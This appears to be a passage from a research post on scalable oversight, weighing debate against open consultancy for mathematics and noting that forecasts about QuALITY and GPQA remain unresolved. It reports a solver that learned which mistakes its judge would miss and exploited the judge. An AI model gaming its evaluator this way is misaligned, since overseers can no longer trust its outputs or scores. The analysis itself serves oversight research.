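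If the solver without a critic counts as an open consultant, this is evidence against Roger's view for mathematics. In the toy model's terms, the solver learned which mistakes the judge would miss, so the predictable share λ was not small. But the solver could write any solution, which gave it many more ways to exploit the judge than a choice between two fixed answers would. Roger also wanted a judge trained to score each argument as if a coin toss had picked the side, but this judge received no further training.

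As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared debate with open consultancy on QuALITY or GPQA using experts trained for each, so both of Roger's forecasts are still unresolved.
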